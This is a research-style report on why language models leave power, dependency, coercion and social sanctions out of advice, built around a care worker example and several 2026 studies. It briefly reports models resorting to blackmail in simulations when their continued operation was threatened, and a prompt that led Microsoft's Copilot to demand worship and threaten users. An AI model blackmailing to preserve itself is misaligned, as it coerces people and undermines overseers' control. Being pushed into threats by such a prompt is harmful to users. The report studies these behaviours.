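# Why language models leave power, coercion and social enforcement out of their answers, and how to find the cause

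## The question and the three explanations

A large language model is a program that has learned from a vast amount of text to predict what comes next, and that its developers have then trained to answer questions. People ask these models for help with problems involving employers, landlords, relatives and officials. These problems often involve power: who needs whom, who can make whose life harder, and what happens to a person who breaks the rules. Models often explain or advise on these situations without mentioning any of this. The cause could be the model's design, the text it learned from, or the later training that made it an assistant, and each would need a different remedy. For example, more text about coercion will not help a model that already knows plenty about it but has learned to leave it out.

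In a constructed example, a care worker lives in her employer's house. He also sponsors her visa and pays her wages. Most weeks he asks her to sit with his mother through the evening, unpaid, and she agrees. She describes this to a model and asks why she keeps agreeing. The model's answer is warm and sounds sensible: she may find it hard to disappoint people, and she should communicate her needs openly and set clear boundaries.

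Nothing in that answer is false, and it would do quite well for a freelance designer with savings and three other clients. For the care worker it leaves out:

- her dependency, since her right to stay in the country, her bed and her income all come from one man;
- an implied threat, since he need not spell out what would follow a refusal for her to think of it;
- the likely sanction, such as a bad reference, or word among local families that she is difficult;
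- the cost of leaving, since job, home and visa would go together.

In this report, an omission is a relevant fact about power, coercion, dependency or sanctions that the situation contains but the answer leaves out. The fact must be in the situation because a model can also make the opposite error and exaggerate punishment. To mark an answer fairly, a grader has to know which of these facts the situation contains, and that requires defining everyday terms such as "power" and "coercion" more precisely.

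### Power and dependency

Power is the ability of one party to get another to do what the other would not otherwise do. This definition follows the political scientist Robert Dahl, who developed it in *The Concept of Power* (1957) using an example about traffic. If a man on a street corner "commands" every driver to keep to the right, and they all do, he has no power over them, because they would have kept right anyway. A policeman who diverts the same traffic from its usual route does have some power over the drivers.

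Dahl expressed "otherwise" as a difference between two probabilities. If p1 is the probability that B does something when A acts, and p2 is the probability that B does it when A does not act, then the amount of A's power is M = p1 − p2. In his example, a student has about a 1 in 100 chance of reading a certain book over the holidays, and a teacher's polite request doesn't change that. A threat to fail him raises the chance to 99 in 100, so the teacher's power over whether he reads the book is 0.98. Dahl also thought it nearly useless to say that A has power over B without stating its base (the resources A can exploit), its means (what A does with them, often a threat or a promise), its scope (which of B's actions it affects) and its amount.

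For the care worker, the base is the sponsorship, the room and the wages. The means is a friendly question at six o'clock, and the scope is her evenings and possibly her weekends. If she stays 95 times in 100 when he asks and would stay 5 times in 100 if he didn't (invented figures), the amount is the difference, 0.90.

A polite request had no effect on Dahl's student, but it is nearly enough to make the worker in M agree. She may agree because of what her employer controls or because she is fond of his mother, and we can't tell which from M alone. To find out, we would have to keep the request, change a single fact, such as whether her visa lets her change employer freely, and see whether she still agrees. Two scenarios that differ only in one such fact are a minimal pair. The same method works on a model. If its advice stays the same when the visa rule changes, the rule played no part in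 the advice.

Why control over a visa should give anyone a hold over someone's evenings is a question for the sociologist Richard Emerson. Emerson (1962), in *Power-Dependence Relations*, objected to the habit of calling people powerful, as if power were something they carried about with them. He located it in the relation. One person's dependence on another rises with how much they want the things the other can grant or deny, and falls with how easily they can get those things elsewhere. He then set the power of A over B equal to the dependence of B on A:

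P_AB = D_BA

Likewise, B's power over A equals A's dependence on B (P_BA = D_AB). Emerson called the difference between the two powers a power advantage. The equations are less exact than they look, because he specified only whether need and alternatives raise or lower dependence, and left the precise function to be determined by observation.

Resource dependency is one party's need for something (pay, housing, a permit) that another party controls and that is hard to get elsewhere. The care worker's (B's) dependence on her employer (A), written D_BA, is high because she needs what he controls and would struggle to get it elsewhere. Emerson noted that an employee depends less on the present employer when other jobs are available, and that how hard those jobs are to reach also matters. She might well find another family that needs a carer, but finding one that will also sponsor a visa is harder,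 and she would have to search while living in her present employer's home. The employer also depends on her (D_AB), because he needs someone his mother trusts at night, and he needs her quite badly if replacements are scarce. An answer that described her as helpless would therefore also get the relation wrong.

Emerson treated power as a potential, which becomes visible only when A makes a demand that B would rather refuse. His account therefore covers cases that Dahl's measure misses. If, after some months, she starts staying on in the evenings before anybody asks, p2 rises towards p1 and M falls towards zero. By Dahl's measure, the employer then has almost no power over her evenings, although she can leave no more easily than before. An accurate diary of that household would record no exercise of power, which is worrying because models learn from written records.

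Emerson's account also gives a way to judge advice. He distinguished cost reduction, in which the weaker party changes her values so that complying hurts less, from four balancing operations, which change the dependence itself. B, the weaker party, can come to want less of what A controls; B can find other sources of it; A can come to want more of what B provides; or A can lose other sources of what B provides, as when the weaker parties form a coalition. Advice to think of the extra hours as a gift to an old lady is cost reduction. Looking for another licensed sponsor, saving for a deposit on a room, and agreeing with other carers that none of them will work unpaid evenings are balancing operations. Advice to "set boundaries" is neither, because the carer would be resisting the demand while everything that makes resisting dangerous stayed the same.

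### Coercion

Dependency gives the employer power whether or not he ever abuses it. Coercion is narrower. It means getting someone to act by threatening to leave them worse off than a stated baseline if they refuse. Most modern discussion of coercion goes back to a 1969 essay by the philosopher Robert Nozick. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Coercion* gives a simplified version of his conditions. P coerces Q when P wants to keep Q from doing something and tells Q that doing it will bring a consequence that makes it less attractive than not doing it, and when Q believes this and refrains, partly to make that consequence less likely.

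In this example, the unwanted act is refusing the extra hours. The care worker does not refuse, and we can suppose that fear is part of the reason, but the example does not include a message from her employer conveying a threat. Nozick's conditions fail if he has only ever asked nicely, but they may well hold if he once remarked over dinner that sponsorship paperwork is a lot of trouble to go to for someone inflexible.

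Whether a proposal would leave someone "worse off" depends on the baseline. In Nozick's best-known case, a slave owner who beats a man every day proposes to spare him tomorrow's beating if he performs some act. This is an offer compared with what usually happens, but a threat compared with what ought to happen. Nozick's solution was to use the baseline that the recipient prefers. The care worker's case is milder but has the same structure. Her employer, who habitually pays three weeks late, promises to pay on time if she works on Sunday. The promise is better than his usual conduct, but given what he owes her, it is a threat to withhold wages. A model that used what usually happens as its baseline would misclassify the threat as an offer.

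Alan Wertheimer, whose 1987 book on coercion is still the usual starting point for later work, chose the moral baseline and proposed a two-part test. The proposal must threaten to leave the recipient worse off than she ought to be, typically by violating her rights, and she must have no reasonable choice but to give in. Two workplace cases in Kiener's *Coercion* show why people find a moral baseline attractive. An employer who demands sex from an employee under threat of dismissal coerces her, while one who demands that she do her job under the same threat intuitively does not. But a moral baseline makes lawful force hard to describe, because a police officer who orders a man at gunpoint to drop his weapon seems to be coercing him, even though the officer is acting legitimately.

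David Zimmerman argued that even an offer can coerce if the person making it actively keeps the recipient from something better, as when an employer on an island hires a destitute man for a pittance and also stops anyone from building boats. The care worker's case is similar if her employer keeps her passport. Joel Feinberg went further. He allowed that an offer may coerce someone who has no acceptable alternative even if the person offering did nothing to cause that.

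Philosophers have not settled the matter, but researchers can test language models anyway. A test must state its baseline and specify what the employer said and did, so that two people marking the same answer agree on whether there was a threat to mention. The example as it stands makes the dependency clear but leaves open whether there was coercion, so a good answer would name the dependency and ask whether the employer made a threat.

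### Norms, sanctions and metanorms

People other than her employer may also be putting pressure on her. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Psychology of Normative Cognition* defines norms as a group's rules about what is appropriate, allowed, required or forbidden, and says that social sanctions help to keep them in place. A sanction is a penalty that others impose on someone who breaks a norm, from gossip to arrest. The philosopher Cristina Bicchieri uses the term "social norm" only for informal norms. In *The Rules We Live By*, she lists gossip, open censure, ostracism and dishonour among the penalties for breaking a social norm, and adds that it may go unenforced.

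Bicchieri also says that a norm exists only if enough people believe the rule exists and applies to the situation, expect others to follow it, think others expect them to follow it, and prefer to follow it as long as those expectations hold. Suppose that live-in carers in the town believe they shouldn't count evening hours. The care worker sees others staying late, thinks the families and the other carers would find her grasping if she didn't, and would stop if everyone else stopped. We can then infer rather little about her character from her compliance. Bicchieri also stresses that people mostly comply without deliberating, in response to cues from the situation. That makes "why do I keep agreeing?" a sincere question. The care worker may never have gone through her reasons, and she could learn something from an answer that names them.

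A metanorm is a shared expectation about who should react to a broken norm, and how. This is a little wider than the original use in Axelrod's *An Evolutionary Approach to Norms* (1986), where it meant the willingness to punish someone who failed to enforce a norm. Axelrod offered it as one possible way for norms to hold, in a computer simulation where successful strategies replace less successful ones. In the example, a law on wages may well forbid the unpaid hours, and the neighbour who drops in for coffee knows about them. Others might blame him for keeping silent, or they might blame him for meddling if he spoke up. If they think meddling is worse, the law has little force in that kitchen, and advice to "seek support from people around you" depends on a metanorm that may not exist.

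### How a model is made

A language model is first trained to predict text. The training program gives the model a stretch of text, and the model assigns probabilities to the next token, which is a word or part of a word. The program then compares those probabilities with the actual next token and adjusts the model's internal numbers to reduce the error. It repeats this across a large share of the text on the internet. The result is a base model, which is awkward to talk to. Understanding AI's *The many masks LLMs wear* gives the example of asking a base model "What's the capital of France?" The model may well continue with the same question about Germany and Italy, since such lists are common in its training text. If the prompt presents the question as part of a dialogue between a user and an assistant, the base model will usually supply the assistant's reply.

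Developers next train the base model on example conversations written by people, which makes it more likely to produce similar replies. This step is called supervised fine-tuning. Preference training follows. For InstructGPT, the 2022 forerunner of ChatGPT, OpenAI hired 40 contractors to rank alternative replies by how well they fitted the guidelines for the assistant. It then used reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever earns a high score, to push the model towards the replies the contractors favoured. The target was a helpful, honest and harmless assistant, an idea Anthropic had put forward a few months earlier. Developers have since added other stages, such as Anthropic's training to give its Claude models a more definite character. In this report, "tuning" means all training after the base model, and the "tuned model" is the resulting assistant.

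Once a model is deployed, a system prompt and filters can also change what the care worker reads, without changing the model itself. A system prompt is a set of standing instructions, usually hidden from her, that comes before her message. ChatGPT's first system prompt began with the statement that the model was an assistant trained by OpenAI. A company that runs an advice service can write its own, and may ask for brevity or forbid legal topics. Filters are separate checks that block or replace certain questions or answers.

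So the answer on her screen is poor evidence of what the model has learned. A model represents a fact if it carries the fact in some usable form in its activations, the numbers it computes as it processes a text. It expresses the fact when it puts it into words. A colleague of Timothy B. Lee at Understanding AI gave 143 words of a new article by Lee to the base version of Llama 3.1, an open model from Meta. The model correctly named Lee as the author but imitated him badly when asked to continue the piece, so it had enough information to recognise his writing but not to reproduce it. Tuning can also create a gap between what a model could write and what it ordinarily writes. In February 2024, users of Microsoft's tuned chatbot Copilot found a prompt that addressed it as a tyrant, and it replied with demands for worship and threats of punishment. The tuned model could still write threats fluently,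 though that is very different from noticing that a care worker cannot risk losing her room.

Researchers can test for the difference in several ways. They can ask an open question, like the care worker's, and see whether the model mentions power unprompted. They can ask about power directly with a cued question, such as what she would lose if she refused. They can also train a probe, which is a simple classifier, on the model's activations to test whether they contain a given piece of information, such as whether the worker is allowed to change employers.

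### Three explanations

The limit explanation is that a model omits power because its architecture or training objective keeps it from representing power. The strongest case for it starts from Emerson's account, in which power is a potential. Power consists in what would happen if she refused, and in most of the text she never refuses. To work it out, a reader must combine several scattered facts (who sponsors the visa, who owns the house, how many other sponsors there are) and reason about an event that did not occur. Training on the next token rewards likely wording, and producing likely wording may be easier than reasoning of this kind. The case also draws on formal results about what a transformer, the architecture of nearly all current language models, can compute in a single pass. Finally, a model has nothing at stake, such as a room it could lose. *LLMs grasp morality in concept* (Pock,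 Ye and Moore, 2023) grants that language models lack a material world in which some things matter to them more than others, and so fail to settle on one context among the many that might apply.

Pock and colleagues draw the opposite conclusion from this. They argue that social things such as fairness or gender exist largely in language, so a model of all text is well placed to grasp them without a body. Predicting text may also require some grasp of people's circumstances. A model that has read a novel about a live-in servant, up to the page where her master asks her to stay on, will predict the next page better if it has registered that she has nowhere to go. *Why AI Alignment Failure Is Structural* (Sornette, Lera and Wu, 2026) cites simulations by Anthropic researchers in which many leading models resorted to blackmail when they faced conflicting goals or a threat to their continued operation.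 It is hard to see how a model could blackmail anyone without registering in some form who has a hold over whom. But the settings were artificial and gave the model itself the leverage, so the simulations don't rule out a weaker version of the limit explanation, in which models represent simple cases but fail when the facts are many or far apart.

According to the data explanation, models leave power out because their training text describes it rarely, tacitly or one-sidedly. Bicchieri, who was not writing about language models, gives a good reason to expect this. People mostly do not do what a norm forbids, so an observer cannot tell whether the norm stopped them or they never wanted to do it. Her most striking case comes from Colin Turnbull's study of the Ik, starving hunter-gatherers who mended their roofs at night so that no neighbour could offer help and put them in debt. They did this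 because of the norm of repaying favours, yet nobody was ever seen to obey it. Pock and colleagues add that communities with strong oral traditions barely figure in the digital record. Carers who work fourteen hours a day also presumably write less about those hours than their employers' lawyers do.

An obvious objection to the data explanation is that the written record is full of coercion. Sornette and colleagues conclude that a model learns from treaties, sanctions regimes, debt restructurings and ultimatums that coercive exchange is normal between unequal parties. They also say that everyday co-operation and politeness are common enough in the same text to make a model accommodating by default, before any tuning. Both claims could be true, and together they suggest the most plausible form of the data explanation. On this account, the model has learned about coercion from writing on states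 and companies, while the writing that resembles an answer to the care worker's question is self-help, where people talk about boundaries. This conjecture can be tested, because such a model should do better on a question about a small country and its creditor than on one about a carer and her employer, even when the structure of dependence is the same.

The tuning explanation holds that the model has learned about power but that its developers tuned it, perhaps without meaning to, not to bring power up or act on it. The contractors' rankings could have that effect. Suppose a rater compares two replies to the care worker. One suggests that she may be unable to say no because her employer controls her visa. The other recommends an honest conversation. The rater can't check what is happening in the house, and the reply about the visa might be unfair to the employer, frighten the care worker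 or be wrong about the law. The advice to have an honest conversation is unlikely to draw complaints. A few thousand judgements in favour of the safer reply, each defensible, would teach a model to avoid the subject of power.

Sornette and colleagues argue that preference training changes how prominent different patterns of human interaction are in a model's output, but leaves the learned patterns, including coercive ones, in place. Pock and colleagues argue that alignment "chisels away" moral systems that the base model contained, and may amount to forgetting where values came from. Neither group supports these claims with an experiment in the work cited, but measurements could test where they disagree. If tuning only suppresses the patterns, a probe should detect the facts about the visa as clearly in the tuned model as in the base model. If tuning erases them, the probe should do worse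 after tuning, and anyone who examined only the tuned model would mistake the damage for a limit of the architecture.

### What each explanation predicts

Six kinds of test can distinguish the explanations. The table shows what each explanation predicts when taken alone. It uses suppression as the standard version of the tuning explanation.

| Test | Limit explanation | Data explanation | Tuning explanation |
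|---|---|---|---|
| Cued questions | Answers stay poor and do not track the changed fact in a minimal pair | Good answers on well-documented kinds of power, poor ones on tacit or local kinds | Good answers, far better than on open questions |
| Base against tuned model | Both omit power | Both omit power, most where text is thin | The base model raises power more often than the tuned model |
| Probes | No signal beyond what single words give away | A patchy signal that follows coverage in the text | A clear signal even when the answer omits the fact |
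| Changes to the data | New training text brings stock phrases but no grasp of new cases | New text about power cuts omissions, in unfamiliar cases too | New text for the base model does little; new example answers or rankings do a lot |
| Behaviour in groups | Models do not adjust to who controls what | Models adjust in familiar roles (manager, officer) and fail in unfamiliar ones | Tuned models stay agreeable whoever holds the power, or act on it without naming it; base models do neither as much |
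| Harder or longer problems | Performance falls as the facts to combine grow in number, even on familiar subjects | Performance falls with unfamiliar subjects more than with length | Cued answers hold up; open answers omit power in easy and hard cases alike |

Several cells in the limit and data columns are similar. A model that fails a cued question about the care worker's visa may be unable to represent the dependency, or it may have read too little about sponsored carers. Only changing the training text, or comparing familiar and unfamiliar subjects at equal difficulty, can separate these two explanations. The tuning column differs more from the other two, and cued questions take little effort to run, so it makes sense to start by testing the tuning explanation with them. A good cued answer does not prove that explanation, because a cue such as "what would she lose if she refused?" supplies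 half the analysis, and a model may complete the other half without being able to find the whole by itself. Minimal pairs help with this because both versions have the same cue and only the fact differs.

All three explanations can be true at once. Text prediction may give a model a rough understanding of how workers depend on their employers, weaker for domestic work than for factory work. Preference training may then favour replies that leave out even that. And when a long account mentions the visa in the first paragraph and the overtime in the ninth, the model may fail to connect the two. An experimenter who finds that preference training increases omission has therefore found one contributing cause, but the other two may also be present.

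Sometimes the omissions come from the system prompt, a filter or a length cap rather than from the model. If a system prompt asks for short, supportive replies and no legal advice, a model that could have explained sponsored visas in detail will give the boundaries answer, and the result will look like an effect of tuning. If the prompt forbids immigration but allows pay disputes, the omissions will be patchy and look like gaps in the data. An eighty-word cap leaves room for dependency or for sanctions but hardly for both. Because answers to longer problems lose more to the cap, performance will seem to fall with difficulty, as the limit explanation predicts. An experimenter therefore has to know the system prompt and any filters, or do without them, and give the model enough room to answer, before drawing conclusions from what the answer lacks.

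## Measuring what answers leave out and what they exaggerate

Before looking for a cause, an experimenter has to show that there is a gap to explain. One answer that leaves out the care worker's visa proves little, because the same model might mention it on the next attempt, and a human adviser might have forgotten it too. The experimenter needs a set of scenarios, a way to mark the answers, a check on the marking and human answers for comparison. Two large studies from 2026 made these choices differently and found opposite errors. In one, models were slower than people to tell someone to leave a harmful relationship, and in the other they predicted more punishment than people did.

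### Scenarios and a coding scheme

A scenario has to contain the facts that an answer might leave out, but older tests of social knowledge often lack them. *Measuring Social Norms of Large Language Models* (Yuan, Tang and colleagues, 2024) uses 12,383 questions from American school exercises, and GPT-3.5-Turbo got 89.4% of them right. In one question, the pupil picks the example of a law from four statements, and the right answer is about stopping at a red light. A model can pass such a test without knowing who, if anyone, would punish a driver for not stopping.

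*Social Norm Reasoning in Multimodal Language Models* (2026) has a more suitable design because it varies the consequences as well as the conduct. In one variant, somebody breaks a norm and nothing happens. In another, a bystander scolds the offender. In a third, the bystander also punishes other bystanders for letting the offence pass, which adds a metanorm. The care worker's story could be varied in the same way. Her visa could allow a change of employer or forbid it, her employer could have remarked on the paperwork or kept quiet, and the last carer who refused to work an evening could have kept her job or lost it. The set also needs scenarios with little or no power in them, such as the freelance designer's, to catch models that report coercion where there is little or none.

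For each scenario, the experimenter should write down the relevant facts before reading any answers. Otherwise the list tends to grow or shrink to suit whatever the models happened to write. For the care worker it might look like this:

| Element | What the scenario contains | Omission | Exaggeration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dependency | Her visa, room and wages all come from one man | The answer treats her as free to refuse | The answer describes her as helpless |
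| Threat | She reports none, and it is unclear what he has said about refusing | The answer does not ask | The answer states that he is threatening her |
| Sanction | A bad reference or local gossip is likely | The answer gives no cost of refusing | The answer predicts certain deportation |
| Exit | Job, home and visa would go together, but another licensed sponsor might exist | "Look for another job", with nothing about the visa or the room | The answer says that she can never leave |

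Coders, the people who mark the answers, can record each fact as absent, hinted at, stated or exaggerated. They should use a separate column for whether the answer tells her what to do, because an answer can explain her dependence in detail and still leave the decision to her, or tell her to quit tonight without mentioning where she would sleep.

At least two people should mark the same answers independently. Simple percentage agreement overstates their reliability when a fact rarely comes up. Suppose each coder finds a threat mentioned in 10 of 100 answers, and they agree on 88 of the 100. They would still agree on about 82 if they marked answers at random at those rates. Cohen's kappa, a standard correction, divides the agreement beyond chance by the most there could have been, which gives (0.88 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or 0.33. That low figure is fair because both coders found a threat in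 only 4 of the 16 answers where at least one did. A language model would cost less than a human coder, but a model that overlooks dependency when giving advice may also overlook it when marking advice.

The list of facts is enough to show that an answer omitted something. Finding out whether models omit more than people do also requires human answers, and the result depends heavily on who gives them. A solicitor who handles immigration cases would probably raise the visa in the first minute, while a friend may not know that sponsorship exists. Strangers online are a fair comparison in one respect, because they, like the model, have only the care worker's own account to go on. But answers on a popular forum also reflect its users' tastes.

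### Advice on whether to leave

In *Recognition Without Authorization*, Tom van Nuenen (2026) took the human answers from r/relationship_advice, a Reddit forum where people describe trouble with a partner to strangers, and readers vote on the replies. He collected posts made between October 2025 and January 2026, of which 11,565 had at least one reply of 200 characters or more with a score of five or higher. For each of these posts, he used the highest-voted qualifying reply as the human answer. He then gave the text of each post, without its title or any instructions, to Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, GPT-4.1-nano, DeepSeek v3.2 and Ministral 8B.

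He compared the answers by counting words. One list holds "leave words" such as "break up", "divorce", "walk away" and "run", and another holds "stay words" such as "communicate", "compromise" and "couples therapy". The leave ratio is the first count as a share of both:

leave ratio = leave words / (leave words + stay words)

The people's replies had a leave ratio of 0.58. DeepSeek came closest at 0.40, followed by Gemini at 0.37, GPT-4.1-nano at 0.22 and Ministral at 0.20. The models also preferred hedges ("might", "perhaps") to words of certainty more strongly than people did, and used words from therapy, such as "boundaries" and "healing", at two to nearly five times the rate. People used such words only on posts where they seemed to fit, while the models used them even on a post about splitting the rent, where the favoured human reply was to divide it according to income.

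Van Nuenen's central claim is that the models recognise harm but do not give anyone permission to act on it. The models used terms like "gaslighting" and "red flag" about as often as people did. To measure how far replies went beyond naming the harm, he sorted phrases into four levels: outright permission ("you can leave"), conditional permission ("if he doesn't change, consider leaving"), statements of what someone deserves, and sympathy. The two kinds of permission outnumbered the other two levels by 5 to 1 in people's replies, but were outnumbered by about 4 to 1 in the models' answers.

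For example, a woman wrote in one post that her husband monitored her phone, criticised her friendships and had begun to time her trips to the grocery store. The top reply called this controlling behaviour, told her she didn't need his permission to live her life, and advised her to start making an exit plan. GPT-4.1-nano acknowledged that she felt "frustrated and constrained", then suggested an open conversation about boundaries and perhaps couples counselling. The exit plan is one of Emerson's balancing operations because it would reduce her dependence on her husband. The conversation wouldn't reduce that dependence, and it could go badly because he is so controlling.

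The models' answers differed. Another woman had a boyfriend who expected her to cook, clean and travel 70 miles to see him, and who told her he could just hire a chef. DeepSeek called the arrangement servitude and told her to run. GPT-4.1-nano analysed the power imbalance but concluded very little from it. It identified the same unequal contributions and control, under seven numbered headings, then ended by inviting her to reconsider the relationship.

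If the models held back only because they were unsure, they should have come closer to people on the clear cases. Van Nuenen tested this on 891 posts that all four models had independently classed as involving harm, and on 153 posts where at least 70% of the qualifying human comments contained leave language. These high-consensus posts mostly concerned abuse, infidelity or threats to safety. The table gives his leave ratios. Where he reports the four models separately, it shows their simple average.

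| Posts | People | Models | Difference | Models as a share of people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 11,565 | 0.58 | 0.30 | 0.28 | 51% |
| 891 that every model classed as harmful | 0.64 | 0.39 | 0.25 | 61% |
| 153 with high consensus | 0.87 | 0.46 | 0.41 | 53% |

On the high-consensus posts, the models' leave ratio was about half as high as people's. Van Nuenen reports that the difference grows as he raises the consensus threshold, from 0.17 when half the comments must contain leave language to 0.34 when 80% or 90% must. He concludes that there is a limit to how directive the models' advice gets, however clear the situation is.

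### How much the leave ratio can bear

The models seem to respond to how bad a situation is, roughly in step with people but from a much lower starting point. The table does not support a fixed ceiling, because all four models used a larger share of leave words on the high-consensus posts than on posts in general. Their average rose by about half, from 0.30 to 0.46, and the people's ratio also rose by half, from 0.58 to 0.87. The difference between them widened because the people started higher. On the posts that every model classed as harmful, the difference was slightly smaller than usual.

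The way he selected the 153 posts also inflates the difference. He chose them because the human comments were full of leave words and then compared the models with the top human comment, so the human figure was bound to be high. A fairer test would pick the clear cases another way, for instance by asking people who work with victims of abuse to judge the danger from the post alone. He also gives the difference at the 70% threshold as 0.30, whereas the ratios he reports for the same posts differ by 0.41 on average. The direction is the same either way, but the exact rate of widening is unreliable.

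The leave ratio is a share of words, so a ratio half the human figure doesn't mean that the models told half as many people to leave. "Communicate your decision to leave" scores one leave word and one stay word, although it doesn't suggest staying. The comparison of permission with validation has a similar weakness. Suppose a human reply has five phrases of permission and one of sympathy, and a model's reply has the same five and twenty of sympathy. The ratio of permission to sympathy goes from 5:1 to 1:4, although both replies give the same amount of permission. Van Nuenen reports that sympathetic phrases, which the models used over 100 times as often as people, account for most of the reversal.

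Two people checked the word counts by comparing 50 matched pairs of human and model answers. Both saw a clear difference in how far the answers leaned towards leaving in only 20 pairs, and they agreed on which leaned further in all 20. In the other 30, at least one of them saw no clear difference or thought the question did not apply. They agreed on which answer was more certain in 24 of 25 cases, and on which was more therapeutic in 44 of 44. This is good evidence that the models lean the way he says they do, but much weaker evidence of how far they lean.

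Van Nuenen chose the four models partly for their low cost, and none was at the frontier when he ran them in January 2026. The access code he lists for DeepSeek v3.2 also appears to belong to an earlier version. A stronger model might do better, or might write a more fluent version of the same answer. To see whether the models lacked the ability to answer differently, he asked them to answer 500 posts as a member of the forum would. The difference in leave language shrank by 38% and the difference in hedging by 48%, so the models could write more directly than they did by default. But the difference in permission grew by 77%. He thinks safety training is the most likely cause of the caution, but he tested no base model and says his design can't separate the effects of tuning from those of the training text or the architecture.

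The human side of the comparison has problems too. Reddit's voting rewards bluntness, and van Nuenen deliberately treats the forum as an extreme case because its strong norms make a difference easy to measure. A comparison with counsellors or friends would probably show a smaller difference. Commenters also agree most about the kinds of story they know well. Posts about controlling behaviour make up 28% of the high-consensus set but 8% of the full set, while posts about family conflict, emotional dependency or cultural differences are well under half as common in the high-consensus set as in the full set. Agreement among commenters may therefore reflect how familiar a story is as much as how dangerous the situation is.

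A more basic problem, which van Nuenen raises himself, is that the forum's advice assumes people have their own money and somewhere else to go. "Leave" is good advice for a woman with a salary and a lease in her name. The same advice to the care worker would ignore her visa, her bed and her wages, yet it would still score well on the leave ratio. The human baseline therefore omits dependency too, though some commenters do better. On a post about a manipulative older partner, the top commenter said he had made the poster feel unable to leave, and added that the partner's visa was his own responsibility. But van Nuenen's word lists can't distinguish that reply from one that only says "dump him". A model tuned to match the forum would tell more people to leave, and might never mention what they would lose by leaving.

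### The case for restraint

Perhaps the models are right to hold back, because an adviser who has only a post hears one side, doesn't know what the writer left out and won't find out how things went. Van Nuenen acknowledges these limits and adds that the forum cannot check whether leaving is possible.

Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, provide some evidence that directive advice from a model can do harm. They searched 1.5 million Claude conversations from a week in December 2025 for ones that might distort a user's beliefs, replace the user's values with the model's, or let the model make decisions that ought to rest on the user's values. A Claude model rated each risk from none to severe. Anthropic, which employs several of the researchers, reports severe risk in about 1 in 1,300 conversations for beliefs, 1 in 2,100 for values and 1 in 6,000 for actions. Moderate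 or severe risk of any kind was much more common in conversations about relationships and lifestyle, at about 8%.

A cluster of the severe cases reads much like r/relationship_advice. The model had called partners "abusive", "toxic" or "narcissistic", and had told users "you must leave" and "block them". Advice that would have narrowed van Nuenen's gap can therefore count as a danger here. But a single reply telling a frightened woman to plan her exit is very different from these conversations. They ran from 15 exchanges to more than 200, and the users asked for one verdict after another and accepted them without reasoning for themselves.

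In about 50 instances, people sent a partner, a relative or someone they were courting a message that the model had drafted or coached them on, and many soon regretted it. One complaint was that the message "wasn't me". The researchers regard such counts as a lower bound, because people who regret a message may not return to the chat to say so.

Searching conversations for regret will find more of the harm done by saying too much than of the harm done by saying too little. Someone who stays in a bad situation because the advice was vague may never connect the two, and has no specific event to report, such as losing a friend after sending a harsh message. The check on the model's ratings was also loose. Over 95% of them fell within one level of a human rating, but the scale has only four levels, so "moderate" counted as close enough to "severe".

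The researchers' definitions suggest how far an assistant's restraint should go. They count people as disempowered if, among other things, they have inaccurate beliefs about reality, and they give the lowest risk rating to an assistant that provides accurate information and is modest about what it can't know. An assistant easily meets this standard if it tells the care worker that her visa depends on her employer, so refusing him may carry a risk, but not if it tells her that he is using the visa to control her, which is a guess about his motives. Other people's states of mind were the most common subject of distorted beliefs in the data.

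Restraint is thus a good reason not to judge the employer's character, and usually a good reason not to tell her to leave, but it is not a reason to omit the visa. In an acute crisis, such as violence at home, Sharma and colleagues think that immediate safety should come before the user's autonomy. Some of Van Nuenen's 153 posts involve threats to safety, and for those even an advocate of restraint might want something firmer than an open conversation. The coding scheme therefore needs to record facts, verdicts and instructions separately, whereas a leave ratio combines them.

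### Predictions of punishment

Models err in the opposite direction when asked how others will react to a broken rule. *Beyond Right and Wrong* (Rai, Kuang and colleagues, 2026) introduces NormReact, a test built from 450 short stories in which somebody breaks an everyday norm, such as by wearing a brother's underwear or taking credit for a colleague's work. Each of 871 raters recruited online read three stories, and at least three people rated every story. They judged how the offender and various observers would feel, and what the observers would and should do. The options ranged from doing nothing, through gossip, avoidance and confrontation, to telling the authorities, and also included praise.

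The observers were close ties (family and good friends), weak ties (colleagues and acquaintances) or strangers. The raters expected close ties to do nothing in 22% of cases, weak ties in 38% and strangers in 60%. They expected close ties to confront the person directly in 35% of cases, weak ties in 12.5% and strangers in 8%. People seem to think that telling someone off requires some standing in their life. The raters also expected a fair amount of gossip, though they said it shouldn't happen.

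Rai and colleagues put the same questions to six tuned models, three of them closed (GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5) and three smaller and open (GPT-OSS-20B, Llama 4 Scout and Gemma 3 12B). Overall, the models predicted sanctions where people expected none. They did worst on gossip, which the open models overestimated by up to 66% for weak ties. When asked what observers should do, the models moved from gossip to open confrontation, while people still favoured restraint.

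The models also mispredicted feelings. The open models predicted too much anger and disgust from observers, and the closed ones too much contempt from acquaintances and strangers. Nearly all of them underpredicted the shame or guilt that people ordinarily expect a close relative to feel over what somebody else has done. Raters gave these two feelings a combined share of about 19% for close ties, while the models gave them 4% to 11%, and almost nothing for anyone more distant. A model that predicts only condemnation from a sister will not predict that she might feel partly responsible and try to repair the damage.

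Calling the models too punitive oversimplifies the results. The closed models and GPT-OSS shifted towards inaction when the observer was a stranger, though not reliably enough to match people. Llama and Claude made nearly opposite mistakes about strangers. Llama caught 96% of the reactions that people expected, but people expected only 69% of the reactions it predicted. Claude caught 73%, and people expected 80% of the reactions it predicted. The usual summary score hardly distinguishes the two models, but a user who asked each of them "will people there be angry with me?" would get too many warnings from Llama and sometimes no warning from Claude when one was due.

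That score, F1, combines the share of predicted reactions that were right (precision) with the share of expected reactions that the model predicted (recall), and is high only when both are high. For what observers would do, Rai and colleagues first give average F1 scores of 0.8 for close ties, 0.7 for weak ties and 0.48 for strangers. They later give 0.69 for close ties and 0.56 for weak ties, apparently for the same task, and don't explain the change. Scores fall as social distance grows in both sets, so that trend is fairly reliable, but it would be unwise to quote either set as the measured accuracy. For what observers should do, the scores are 0.62 and 0.46, lower than in either set.

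Part of the fall may also come from how F1 is calculated, since the score drops when sanctions are rarer even if the model detects them equally well. Suppose a model catches 80% of real sanctions and raises a false alarm in 20% of the cases without one (invented figures). If sanctions occur in 75% of cases, its F1 is about 0.86. If they occur in 35%, its F1 is about 0.74, because a larger share of the sanctions it predicts are false alarms. Sanctions by strangers are rarer, so some decline was to be expected, but this probably doesn't explain all of it, because human raters scored by the same method remained stable across all three distances.

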